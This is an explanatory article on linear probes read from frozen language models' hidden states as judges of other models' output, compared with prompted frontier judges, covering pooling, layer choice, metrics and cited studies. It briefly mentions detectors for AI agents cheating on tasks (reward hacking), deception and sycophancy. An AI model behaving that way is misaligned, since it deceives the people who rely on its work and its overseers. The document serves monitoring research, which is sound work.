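# Linear probes on frozen language models as judges of other models' behaviour, compared with zero-shot frontier judges

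## What is a linear probe judge, and what is it compared with?

A linear probe judge checks text that an AI model has written. It passes the text through a second language model and applies a small trained classifier to the numbers that model computes while processing it. Depending on its training, the classifier can estimate how likely the text is to contain invented facts, to flatter the user, or to show that an AI agent cheated on its task. The usual alternative is to ask a strong language model for a verdict in words.

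Suppose an insurer answers customers' questions with a closed model, which a vendor provides over the internet while keeping its inner workings private. Software finds the relevant policy documents, and the model writes an answer from them. The policy gives customers 30 days to file a claim, but the model writes 60. The insurer wants to catch such answers before they go out, and it cannot look inside the model for signs of an error.

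One way to check whether documents support everything in a model's answer is to send the documents, the question and the answer to a frontier model, one of the most capable models available, and ask it. Another is to run the same text through an open model, whose weights anyone may download, and read that model's internal states. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) takes the second approach. Its open model, called the observer, processes the documents, the question and the finished answer once, without generating any text. A classifier then converts the observer's internal states into a probability that the answer is unsupported. The detector uses only the text of the answer, not the internal states of the generator, the model that wrote it.

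### Inside the observer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's vector using the tokens before it, so by the middle of the stack the vector for "60" can carry information about the policy document that came earlier. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state, or in many papers an "activation". The four observers that Rathmayr and colleagues used have 28 to 48 layers and hidden states of 2,048 to 5,120 numbers.

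In ordinary use, a language model converts the last layer's vector for the final token into a probability for every possible next token, picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. An observer processes the text only once, to produce the hidden states, and doesn't compute next-token probabilities or generate any text.

An answer of 200 tokens leaves 200 hidden states at every layer, while the classifier needs one vector. Rathmayr and colleagues average the states of the answer's tokens at one layer near the middle of the stack, a step known as pooling. O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Direction of Truth*, the paper that introduced the term "observer paradigm", took only the state at the full stop that closes the last sentence. Whichever way the vector *h* comes about, the linear probe then computes

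score = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *w* holds one weight for each number in *h*. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, sums the products and adds a constant *b*. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*) converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. With a toy hidden state of (2, −1, 1), weights of (1, 0.5, −0.5) and *b* = 0, the total is 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1 and the score is 0.73.

Training sets *w* and *b* and requires labelled examples, which a frontier model working from instructions alone does not need. The observer's own weights, usually billions of them, stay frozen during training. The probe is deliberately simple and cannot, for instance, give one component more weight only when another is high. If a weighted sum is enough to separate supported from unsupported answers, the observer's layers have already done the difficult computation needed to tell them apart.

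Probes of this kind go back to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer of image-recognition networks to see how well a linear rule could identify an image's class from that layer alone. They kept the probes' training from influencing the network, so that measuring it would not change it. A frozen observer is likewise unchanged by the probe's training. Alain and Bengio wanted to understand the network itself, whereas the insurer only wants the probe's output.

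### Asking for a verdict

A prompted judge receives an instruction together with the text and writes its verdict. The judging is zero-shot if the instruction contains no labelled examples of the task. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of the practice, at a time when the pressing question was which of two chatbots people would prefer. It describes judges that pick the better of two answers, judges that grade a single answer, and judges that grade with a reference solution. Comparing pairs takes many more judgements as chatbots are added, since ten chatbots make 45 pairs for every question. Grading one answer at a time avoids this, but Zheng and colleagues warned that such a judge may miss small differences and that its grades may shift when the underlying model changes.

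Zero-shot frontier judges are appealing largely because they are convenient. A user can specify a new criterion in a sentence of English, and the judge can give reasons for its verdict, whereas a probe outputs only a single number.

Cost is a drawback of the zero-shot frontier judge. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) gives a rough estimate, based on list prices rather than measured costs, of one US cent per GPT-5.4 verdict on an agent transcript of about 10,000 tokens. At that rate, judging a million transcripts would cost about $10,000, and each rerun with a changed instruction would add to that.

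The wording of the instruction also affects a prompted judge's verdicts. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 judges from six providers with pairs of instructions that request the same yes-or-no decision, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" Each judge also received the identical instruction twice, to measure how often it disagreed with itself. After subtracting that disagreement, rewording still changed verdicts. A probe has a similar problem, because the observer must receive text in the same template as during training, but nobody has reason to rephrase the template once it is set.

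The order in which two answers appear can change which one a judge prefers. *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) measured this on 534 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, a test set for AI judges, using four open models as judges: three sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B. Each judged every pair in both orders. Swapping the answers changed the judge's preference on 32% to 50% of pairs, depending on the judge. To rule out random variation, the team repeated 100 of the pairs in the original order. No verdicts changed, whereas swapping the same 100 pairs changed between 19 and 47 verdicts, depending on the judge. On pairs that flipped, the verdict in the original order matched the benchmark's reference 47–51% of the time, which is about chance, compared with 60–69% on the rest.

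Those judges are small, and the insurer would be paying for a much larger one. Frontier models do better but still have the fault. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) showed models pairs of machine-learning experiment plans in which one plan contained a planted flaw. Anthropic's Opus 5 and Fable 5 picked the sound plan in 86–88% of single presentations, but in both orders for only 78–79% of pairs. These figures imply that the verdict changed with the order on roughly one pair in six. That share probably overstates the everyday rate, since the team had removed pairs that a panel of models solved in both orders. Some of the changes may also be chance, because the team mostly ran each order only once.

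As a remedy, Zheng and colleagues proposed in 2023 that every pair be judged in both orders and a winner declared only if the verdicts agree. This doubles the number of calls. The insurer is checking one answer at a time and has no pair to swap, so the faults that matter to it are wording and cost.

Researchers compare probes with different kinds of prompted judge. Some prompt the observer model itself, which holds the model constant and tests only whether reading its hidden states works better than prompting it. Others prompt a frontier model, which compares a small model plus labelled data with a far stronger model without labelled data. The insurer faces this second choice, and a result from one comparison does not establish the result of the other.

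### Where the probe attaches

The term "linear probe" covers several setups that are easy to confuse because they all use the same kind of classifier. They differ in which model's activations the classifier takes as input.

An own-state probe takes the generator's hidden states as input. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) describes one for safety checks. It uses the hidden states that a model already serving users computes while producing its reply, so no second model has to run. These states may also hold information that doesn't appear in the reply. But the operator needs access to them, which rules out the insurer's closed model, and a probe trained on one generator doesn't work on another.

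An observer probe takes in the hidden states of a separate model that reads the finished text. It can judge any generator, open or closed, but a probe trained on one observer does not fit another. The observer can also be asked a question about the text. In *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave a model two texts, asked which was better, and completed the reply themselves, once with "1" and once with "2". The model gets the same question a prompted judge would get, but the probe produces the verdict from the difference between the two resulting hidden states.

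A text-embedding probe is a classifier that uses the output of an embedding model instead of the hidden states of a chat model. An embedding model converts a whole text into a single fixed-length vector, which software such as search engines can compare with the vectors of other texts. Because there is only one vector per text, the developer doesn't have to choose a layer. *Reflex-Guard* (2026), for example, uses a linear classifier on embeddings from the BGE family to sort users' prompts into harmful and benign. It does not judge a model's output, but the same method would work for that.

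The categories of observer and embedding model overlap. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026) points out that several current embedding models are built on large language models. Buckmann and Hill (2025), in *Improving text classification*, a Bank of England working paper, used a small generative model as a source of embeddings. The encoder in Belenky and colleagues' detector is harder to classify. They trained it from scratch on labelled agent transcripts before fitting a linear probe, so the task had already shaped the vectors.

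Observer probes and text-embedding probes need only the generator's text, as does a prompted frontier judge, so they are direct alternatives to it. Own-state probes, by contrast, show what a detector can do with access to the generator's internal states, which an outside judge lacks.

### Scoring the judges

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a judge scores a random positive above a random negative. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a judge gives three fabricated answers, the positives, scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and gives three sound answers, the negatives, scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. There are nine possible pairs of a positive and a negative. The positive at 0.9 outscores all three negatives, and those at 0.6 and 0.4 each outscore two, so the positive scores higher in seven of the nine pairs and the AUROC is about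 0.78.

In the other half of their study, Shaik and colleagues tried to predict the flips, and they used the same measure to score the predictions. They trained a linear probe on each judge's own hidden state just before its first verdict, with no information from the swapped run. The AUROC ranged from 0.62 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.85 for the largest Qwen3 judge. An AUROC of 0.85 means that the probe scores a pair that flips higher than one that does not 85% of the time.

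AUROC needs graded scores, but a prompted judge may give only a yes or a no. Ties then count as half a win. If the judge above had answered "yes" for every score over 0.5 and "no" for the rest, its AUROC would fall from 0.78 to 0.67, even though the underlying scores were the same. Comparing such a judge with a probe that gives continuous scores therefore favours the probe. Researchers can avoid this by asking the judge for a numerical rating or, where the model exposes it, by using the probability of the word "yes" as the score.

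Users must also choose a threshold above which the system raises an alarm. At 0.5, the example judge catches two of the three fabrications and wrongly flags one sound answer. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is two thirds, and so is recall, the share of fabrications caught. The F1 score, their harmonic mean, is 0.67. At 0.35, the judge catches all three fabrications with the same single false alarm, which raises F1 to 0.86. A low F1 can therefore be due to a badly chosen threshold rather than a poor ranking.

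Another measure is the share of true cases the judge catches at a false-alarm rate fixed in advance. If the insurer tolerates no false alarms, the threshold must be above 0.7, and the judge catches one fabrication in three. Papers often allow false alarms on 5% of sound answers and report the detection rate at that limit. When the fault is rare, even a 5% rate can mean that most alarms are false. If 100 of 10,000 answers are fabricated, a judge that catches 80 of them at a 5% false-alarm rate also flags 495 of the 9,900 sound answers, so only about one alarm in seven is real.

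## How is such a probe built and trained?

Rathmayr and colleagues call their detector the Grounding Probe. They trained it on RAGTruth, a collection of nearly 18,000 answers that six language models wrote from supplied documents. Human annotators marked every stretch of text that the documents do not support. The team reduced these marks to one label per answer, which is 1 if the annotators marked anything and 0 otherwise.

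The training part has 15,090 answers. The test part has 2,700, split equally between question answering, summarisation and data-to-text (writing a description from structured records). GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama 2 each wrote 450 of them. About 35% of the test answers contain something unsupported, ranging from 9% for GPT-4 to 56% for Mistral-7B.

### From text to probability

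The observer's input consists of the retrieved passages, the question, the marker "Response:" and the answer, in that order, with no instruction to check anything. The software cuts inputs longer than 4,096 tokens from the end, where the answer is, so an insurer with a very long policy document could lose the text it wants to check. No RAGTruth test input came near the limit.

After a single pass through the observer, called a forward pass, the software averages the answer tokens' hidden states at one layer. It leaves out the policy document's tokens because they come before the answer, so their vectors are identical whether the answer says 30 days or 60. With *n* answer tokens, the average is

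*h* = (*h*₁ + … + *h*ₙ) / *n*

The next step standardises each component of *h*, using that component's mean μ and standard deviation *s* across the training answers:

*z*ᵢ = (*h*ᵢ − μᵢ) / *s*ᵢ

Some components vary far more than others and can change the score with small weights. Training penalises large weights, so without rescaling, the penalty would affect these components less, whether or not they are useful.

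A projection then shortens the vector to 512 numbers. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the training vectors vary most, without looking at the labels. If the columns of a matrix *P* hold the top 512 directions, the shortened vector is *x* = *P*ᵀ*z*. Finally, logistic regression gives the probability that the answer is unsupported:

*p* = σ(*v* · *x* + *c*)

Training looks for the *v* and *c* that give the correct labels high probability while keeping the weights small. In the usual software convention it minimises

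½‖*v*‖² + *C* × (sum of −log(probability given to the correct label))

A smaller *C* strengthens the penalty on large weights. Rathmayr and colleagues used the default, *C* = 1, and counted errors on the rarer class more heavily so that the two classes had equal influence.

All the steps before the final σ are linear, so the probe reduces to the formula from the previous section, σ(*w* · *h* + *b*). With *S* as the diagonal matrix of standard deviations, the combined weights are *w* = *S*⁻¹*Pv* and the constant is *b* = *c* − *w* · μ. The finished probe therefore needs one dot product, which takes less than half a millisecond.

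In a simplified example of the arithmetic, without the projection, the hidden state is (2, 1), the means are (1, 1), the standard deviations are (0.5, 2), the weights are (0.8, −0.5) and the constant is −0.6.

- Standardising gives ((2 − 1)/0.5, (1 − 1)/2) = (2, 0).
- The score before σ is 0.8 × 2 − 0.5 × 0 − 0.6 = 1.0.
- The probability is σ(1.0) = 0.73.

The collapsed version divides each weight by the standard deviation of its coordinate, giving *w* = (1.6, −0.25), and the constant becomes −0.6 − (1.6 − 0.25) = −1.95. The score for the raw state is then 1.6 × 2 − 0.25 × 1 − 1.95 = 1.0, the same as before.

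The projection adds no computation at this stage, but it restricts which weights training can learn. If a two-number state were projected onto the single direction (0.6, 0.8), the weights on the standardised state could only be multiples of that direction, such as (0.3, 0.4). With 512 components, training sets 513 numbers instead of the 2,049 to 5,121 a full-width probe would need.

Training weighted the classes equally, so a score of 0.73 can be read as a 73% chance that an answer is unsupported only where half of all answers are unsupported. If the score were exactly right in that case, the true chance would be about 23% in a deployment where one answer in ten is unsupported. In the experiments, the largest observer's F1 score at the 0.5 threshold was 0.76 over the whole test set, but only about 0.40 on the two generators with unsupported rates near 10%. The insurer would have to set its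 own threshold.

AUROC, which needs no threshold, ranged from 0.879 with the smallest observer, Qwen2.5 3B, to 0.894 with the largest, Qwen2.5 14B. Summarisation was the hardest task for every observer, with AUROCs of 0.770 to 0.838. The overall figures are somewhat inflated because a probe gains AUROC on the mixed test set merely by scoring Mistral's answers, which are more often unsupported, higher than GPT-4's. Computing AUROC separately for each generator and averaging the results lowered the 14B observer's score from 0.894 to 0.857.

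### Which steps matter

Rathmayr and colleagues varied the steps to see which ones affect the result. The first four rows below come from cross-validation on 5,000 training answers, and the last two come from the test set after training on all 15,090. AUROC values are therefore comparable only within each group.

| Configuration | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
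| Average over answer, chosen middle layer | 0.733 | 0.778 | 0.803 | 0.785 |
| Average over answer, final layer | 0.668 | 0.700 | 0.736 | 0.732 |
| Second-last token of answer, best layer | 0.632 | 0.655 | 0.703 | 0.685 |
| Last token before answer, best layer | 0.524 | 0.523 | 0.522 | 0.523 |
| Test set: full hidden state, *C* = 1 | 0.851 | 0.810 | 0.801 | 0.786 |
| Test set: 512 components, *C* = 1 | 0.879 | 0.884 | 0.894 | 0.888 |

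Averaging across tokens beat reading a single token by at least 0.10 when each method used its own best layer. The last token before the answer is close to useless because its state cannot depend on the answer. The second-last token comes after nearly all of the answer, but an unsupported claim can appear anywhere in a response, and the state of a single late token may retain little trace of it.

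Averaging has not outperformed the alternatives in every study. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that it improved sentiment detection by only 0.006 to 0.015 over using the last token, and none of the gains were statistically significant. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) tested last-token, average and learned pooling on one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). The best pooling method and layer both depended on the behaviour and the data.

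The full-width probe overfits. With the 14B observer, it reached an AUROC of 0.9995 on its own training answers but 0.801 on the test set. It had thousands of weights, so it could fit accidental patterns in the 15,090 training examples. The projection cut the gap between training and test AUROC from 0.087–0.202 to 0.009–0.013. It also changed which observer did best on the test set, from the smallest to the largest.

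A stronger weight penalty also fixes this problem. The team tried 11 values of *C* on the full-width probe, chose one using only the training data, and reached 0.886 to 0.900 on the test set, slightly better than the projection. They kept the projection because it needs no search and because they had decided beforehand to switch only for a gain above 0.015. Projecting to anywhere from 256 to 1,024 components gave nearly the same result.

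Other work supports limiting what the probe can fit. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), on medical hallucinations, found that a probe on 500 random neurons matched or beat one on the full layer in every model tested. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, tested probes on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using paired factual and hallucinated examples. A full-width probe averaged 0.952 with a strong penalty and 0.928 with none.

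Lee and colleagues also looked at what the probe uses. They subtracted the average hidden state of factual examples from that of hallucinated ones. Scoring texts along the resulting direction gave an AUROC of 0.834, and removing the direction reduced detection to chance. Most of the probe's remaining gain came from accounting for how the components vary together, which lets a probe discount directions that vary for unrelated reasons. A small neural network on the same states did no better than the linear probe. But the result may not carry over to freely written answers. In a pilot with one model, the direction found from paired examples gave an AUROC of 0.477, no better than guessing, on answers the model had generated itself.

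Training labels should come from the same kind of task as the deployment. Rathmayr and colleagues also trained probes on question-answering datasets. They used a word-overlap measure to label answers correct or incorrect and gave the observer no source documents. These datasets were 7 to 28 times larger than RAGTruth's training set, yet AUROC on RAGTruth fell to between 0.642 and 0.723. The comparison exaggerates the effect of the labels, because these probes also lacked the projection, read other layers and used observers with weights compressed to 4 bits. The deficit shrinks to 0.08–0.21 against full-width probes trained on RAGTruth, but this gap still includes the layer and precision differences. For the insurer, a few thousand checked answers about its own policies may be more useful than a much larger public collection of trivia questions.

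The model's numerical precision also has to be the same when the probe is trained and when it is used. Operators often store a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, which slightly changes every hidden state. When the team accidentally trained a probe at one precision and ran it at another, AUROC dropped by 0.02 to 0.16. A probe can still work well at low precision. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports an AUROC of about 0.91 for a small neural-network probe on a compressed Llama-3.1-8B.

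### Choosing the layer

Rathmayr and colleagues tested seven layers in the upper half of each observer model and chose one by cross-validation on the training data. Counting back from the output, they chose layer 15 of 36 for Qwen2.5 3B, 12 of 28 for the 7B model, 20 of 48 for the 14B model and 16 of 32 for Llama. The layer chosen for Llama was the earliest of the seven tested, so an even earlier one might have worked better.

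The best layer to probe in one model is a poor guide to the best layer in another, because models differ in depth, width and training data, and nothing in training makes a particular layer do a particular job. In the study of compressed models, the best layers for Llama, Mistral and Qwen were 14, 16 and 19 on the TruthfulQA benchmark, and 15, 18 and 25 on HaluEval-QA.

Expressing the best layer as a fraction of the model's depth only partly removes the differences between models. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found the best layer at 9% of the depth in GPT-2 Small and at 85% in Qwen2.5-7B. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) reports that distance from the final layer varied less between models than relative depth did. For states read just before the answer, the median best layer was 9 to 11 layers from the end in Qwen3 models with 28, 36 and 64 layers, or at 68%, 69% and 83% of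 their depth.

Choosing a slightly wrong layer usually hurts performance only a little, because performance tends to level off over a broad band of layers. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of financial question answering, the best layer for Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B was two thirds of the way up. Llama-3.1-8B did best at half depth, but using the layer at two thirds lowered its AUROC by only 0.013. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026) found that reading every model at five eighths of its depth came within 0.003 of choosing a layer for each model, averaged over five model families.

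Studies disagree about how much worse probes perform on the final layer. Using it lowered AUROC by 0.05 to 0.08 for Rathmayr and colleagues, and by about 0.03 compared with the best layer for Lee and colleagues. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), which used probes to tell true claims from false ones in nine models, found little loss. Only one of its twelve comparisons with the final layer showed a statistically significant difference, which was 0.024. Comparing layers takes little compute, since one forward pass produces the states of all of them. Once they had the states, Lee and colleagues scored every layer on 5,000 examples in about 30 seconds.

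They also combined layers with a method called LayerMix, which trains a separate probe on each of the five layers that score best in cross-validation, then averages the five probabilities. It reached 0.954, compared with 0.941 for the middle layer alone, 0.944 for an average over all layers and 0.952 for the best single layer chosen with hindsight. Its main benefit is that nobody has to pick the best layer in advance. *PARALLAX* (2026) found a larger gain, 0.017 over any single layer, from reading four layers between 60% and 85% of the model's depth.

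### Replacing the average

Averaging over tokens dilutes a signal that only a few tokens carry, especially in long texts. If ten tokens each add 4 to the total score and the rest add nothing, the average rises by 0.4 in an answer of 100 tokens but by only 0.004 in a transcript of 10,000.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found this problem in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, where they used probes to detect cyberattack requests in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained the probes on short prompts and then tested them on very long prompts containing such requests. The averaged linear probe missed 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% in long ones. These were own-state probes reading users' inputs, but an observer probe that averages over a long agent transcript would have the same problem.

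One alternative is to let the probe learn which tokens to count. In an attention probe, which EleutherAI's *attention probes* describes as a way to avoid fixed pooling, a learned vector *q* sets each token's share and a second vector *v* supplies its score:

score = Σⱼ αⱼ (*v* · *h*ⱼ), where αⱼ = exp(*q* · *h*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*q* · *h*ₖ)

If *q* · *h* is 3 for one token and 0 for 99 others, that token receives 17% of the weight instead of 1%. With 9,999 others, it receives 0.2%, so attention does not solve the problem of length. The attention probe that Kramár and colleagues trained on short prompts missed 88% of the long attacks.

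Taking the highest attention-weighted average from any ten-token window cut the misses to 3%, with false alarms on 1.2% of harmless long inputs. Using a maximum also risks false alarms, because a longer text has more chances to produce a high score by accident. One design that picked single highest-scoring tokens caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of the harmless long inputs.

*A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* applies learned weighting twice, first to the tokens within each layer and then to the resulting layer vectors. On ToxicChat, a set of user prompts labelled for toxicity, its Llama-3.2-3B probes reached an F1 of 73.5% with fixed pooling, 80.5% with a simple learned weighting and 84.5% with a larger attention module. The order was the same on two other models. The gains are partly due to a weak baseline, because the fixed version pooled over every layer as well as every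 token, whereas Rathmayr and colleagues first chose a good layer. The three versions also had about 3,000, 100,000 and 35 million trained parameters respectively, so overfitting is a greater concern for the larger ones when labels are scarce.

Learned weighting can also fail when positive cases are rare. The main method in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes each hidden state by its distances to a set of reference examples, and with this method attention pooling did consistently worse than averaging. The paper suggests that training with few positive examples teaches the probe little about which tokens matter. On ordinary hidden states, attention and averaging performed about equally.

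Many papers call all these classifiers probes, but not all of them are linear. A probe is linear in the observer's states if its weights are fixed before it receives a text and its score before σ is a weighted sum of those states. A probe that averages its token scores before σ is still linear, because this gives the same result as scoring the average state. A probe that adds up weighted states from several layers is also linear. LayerMix has five linear parts but is not itself linear, because it averages their probabilities after σ.

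An attention probe is nonlinear because the text determines how much each token counts. Taking the maximum score is also nonlinear, because the text determines which token or window supplies it. The covariance pooling in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) is nonlinear too, because it multiplies components to capture how they vary together across the text.

A nonlinear probe can do some of the detection work itself, so its success is weaker evidence about the observer than a linear probe's. It is also harder to train, because the result can depend on the random starting weights, whereas penalised logistic regression has a single best solution. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 starting points and kept the version that did best on validation data.

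### Sparse-autoencoder features

Another approach trains the probe on the output of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a much longer list of "features", of which only a few are nonzero for any given token. Researchers hope that single features will correspond to recognisable concepts more often than single components of the hidden state do. The probe is linear in the features but not in the hidden state, because the autoencoder sets most features to zero.

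A few such features can replace the whole hidden state as a probe's input. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, had Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 models of 27 billion parameters grade news summaries on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. They recorded the hidden state just before the grade and converted it to features. Using the training summaries, they kept only features that were active unusually often on summaries that experts had rated well, or on those rated badly. This left 42 to 87 features per criterion for Gemma and 44 to 75 for Qwen.

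In seven of eight cases, probes on these features agreed with the experts better than probes on the full state, which has more than 5,000 numbers, but most margins were small. For Gemma on coherence, agreement was 0.681 with the features and 0.679 with the full state, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The features did not make the judgement easier to understand, because the published descriptions of Gemma's selected features mention numbers and code, not qualities of a summary. Summaries of the same article could appear in both training and test data, although the team found little sign that this explained the result.

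Sparse autoencoder features may not improve a probe when labels are plentiful. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that adding feature-based probes to a set of ordinary methods slightly lowered performance when the training data were ample and balanced. Pooling features over many tokens looked more promising in that study, but the survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that the advantage shrank once the ordinary probes could also pool with attention.

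An OpenAI study, *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025), found more favourable results for sparse autoencoders. Probes trained on each feature's maximum over all tokens of a text generally beat a probe on GPT-4o's last-token state. Taking the maximum of each component of the raw activations gave no such benefit. The autoencoder was trained on 136 billion tokens, so the method makes most sense where a suitable one already exists. Probes on its features also transferred relatively poorly from English to other languages.

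### Adding a question to the text

When computing time allows, Tillman and Mossing recommend the simpler change of asking the model about the text and reading its state before it answers. Their template puts the passage first, followed by a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" and a request to answer yes or no. The probe reads the state at the last token, which holds the information the model needs for its reply, so the model does not have to write anything.

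They tested this on passages labelled for harassment and violence, on GPT-4o's answers to difficult factual questions, and on film reviews. The added question improved the last-token probe, but the gain shrank as the number of labelled examples grew. Probes with a question also performed relatively well when trained on English passages and tested on other languages.

Putting the task description both before and after the passage worked slightly better than putting it only at the end. Putting it only at the end takes less compute when running several checks on one text, because the model can process the passage once and reuse that computation for each question. Combining the question with sparse-autoencoder features helped little further.

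The Grounding Probe's template contains no such question. Adding one after the answer would not change the probe's averaged vector, because later tokens cannot change the states of earlier ones. The insurer would have to put the question before the answer or use the final token's state instead of the average. Either change would require retraining the probe.

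## Why can reading a model's hidden states work better than asking it?

A fair comparison of probing and prompting uses the same model for both, as Rathmayr and colleagues did with their four observers. They gave each observer the documents, question and answer that the Grounding Probe receives, asked whether any part of the answer was unsupported, and took the probability of "yes" as the score. AUROC ranged from 0.418 to 0.728 for the prompted observers and from 0.879 to 0.894 for the probes, and the probe led by at least 0.166 on every observer.

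The team wrote only one prompt, did not tune it for any model, and warn that their figures are a lower bound on what prompting could achieve. The 0.418 came from Llama 3.1 8B and is worse than guessing, which suggests the prompt did not suit that model. Reversing its scores would still give only 0.582. The probes also learned from labelled answers, which the prompted observers did not have.

### How a verdict resembles a probe

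A yes-or-no verdict is itself a weighted sum of a hidden state. To choose its next token, a model compares the last layer's state *h*, after a final rescaling, with a fixed vector *u* for each token in its vocabulary. If only "yes" and "no" count, the probability of "yes" is

P(yes) = σ((*u*(yes) − *u*(no)) · *h*)

If *u*(yes) · *h* is 2 and *u*(no) · *h* is 3, the probability is σ(−1) = 0.27. This is the probe's formula, except that the model's original training fixed the weights. A trained probe fits its own weights and its own constant. It can also use an earlier layer and average over many tokens. There are four main explanations for why it might do better:

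- The model works out the right verdict in its middle layers and loses it before the output.
- The model prefers certain answer words, whatever the text.
- The prompt is poor, and a better one would get a better answer.
- The probe has learned the task from its labels, and the model never formed a judgement of its own.

More than one of these explanations can be true at once. Which ones apply matters to the insurer because a poor prompt or a judge's bias toward answering "no" is easy to fix, while a probe that does better because it was trained on labels is limited by the quality of the labels the insurer can collect.

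### Does judging take less capacity than writing?

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose the semantic capacity asymmetry hypothesis, which holds that judging a text takes much less capacity than generating one. On this view, a small model can detect an error in a solution but lacks the capacity to write a sound evaluation, so reading its hidden states would give better judgements than asking it.

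Researchers tested the idea with a method called INSPECTOR. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered questions from GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics) and GPQA (graduate-level science). DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, graded each answer from 1 to 5 on consistency with the question, logic, informativeness, fluency and factual accuracy. The researchers then gave each answer, along with the grading instructions, to four small models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They pooled the models' hidden states at every layer, compressed them to 50 components, added a few summary statistics, and trained classifiers to predict DeepSeek's grade. They ranked the layers by cross-validation and combined several only where this improved the prediction. The best classifier for every dataset and aspect was linear.

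When prompted to separate high-quality answers from low-quality ones, Qwen3-1.7B had an average F1 of 52% across the 15 combinations of dataset and aspect, while probes on its hidden states averaged 81%. For predicting the exact grade, prompting averaged 18% and probing 53%. With Llama-3.1-8B, probing raised the average on the high-versus-low task from 58% to 78%, but it helped little where prompting already worked, such as informativeness on MATH (86.7% prompted, 88.1% probed). The figures for individual combinations are noisy because the team balanced the five grades by discarding data, which left between 17 and 142 test answers per combination.

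The results show that small models' states can predict DeepSeek's grades, but this is weak evidence for the hypothesis. A probe can learn DeepSeek's grading habits from examples, whereas a prompted model has to guess them. The difficulty of composing an evaluation also can't fully explain the gap, because the observers in Rathmayr and colleagues' test had to produce only one word and still did worse than the probes. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B's probes on one mathematics dataset and tested them on the other, F1 for high against low quality was 24–63%, compared with 72–93% within a dataset. If the model's states represented quality in general, the probes should have transferred better.

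### What the written answer throws away

Part of the gap can arise at the last step, when the model turns its probabilities into a word or a number. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, measured this on judges that rate one response at a time. In 50.1% of pairs, Llama 70B, using a scale of 1 to 5, gave a higher rating to the response that GPT-4 preferred. In another 42.5%, it gave both responses the same rating. Ratings also varied across ten runs with random sampling, and even the most consistent of 12 judges gave its most common rating less than 80% of the time.

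A simple remedy is to average the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each one:

weighted rating = Σ *i* × P(*i*)

Suppose a judge gives one response a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 9, and gives another a 90% chance of an 8 and a 10% chance of a 9. Its most likely rating is 8 for both, but the averages weighted by probability are 8.4 and 8.1. The table compares the accuracy of these weighted ratings with that of two other methods, averaged over ten sets of response pairs. One uses the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether the response is good, and the other uses linear probes on the hidden state from which the model would produce its rating. Ties in the written ratings were broken by guessing.

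| Judge | Written rating, 1–10 | Weighted rating | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.79–0.80 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Prometheus-v2 7B | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.73 |

For Phi-4 and Qwen3, one of the two probability methods matched the probe without any labels. Only Prometheus, a model fine-tuned for judging, needed the probe; it did not follow the prompts that the other two methods use. Probes did worse at matching reference grades for single responses. For Phi-4, the correlation with those grades averaged 0.59 for both written and weighted ratings and at most 0.47 for the probes. Girrbach and colleagues suspect that the probes' training objective pushed scores towards the extremes.

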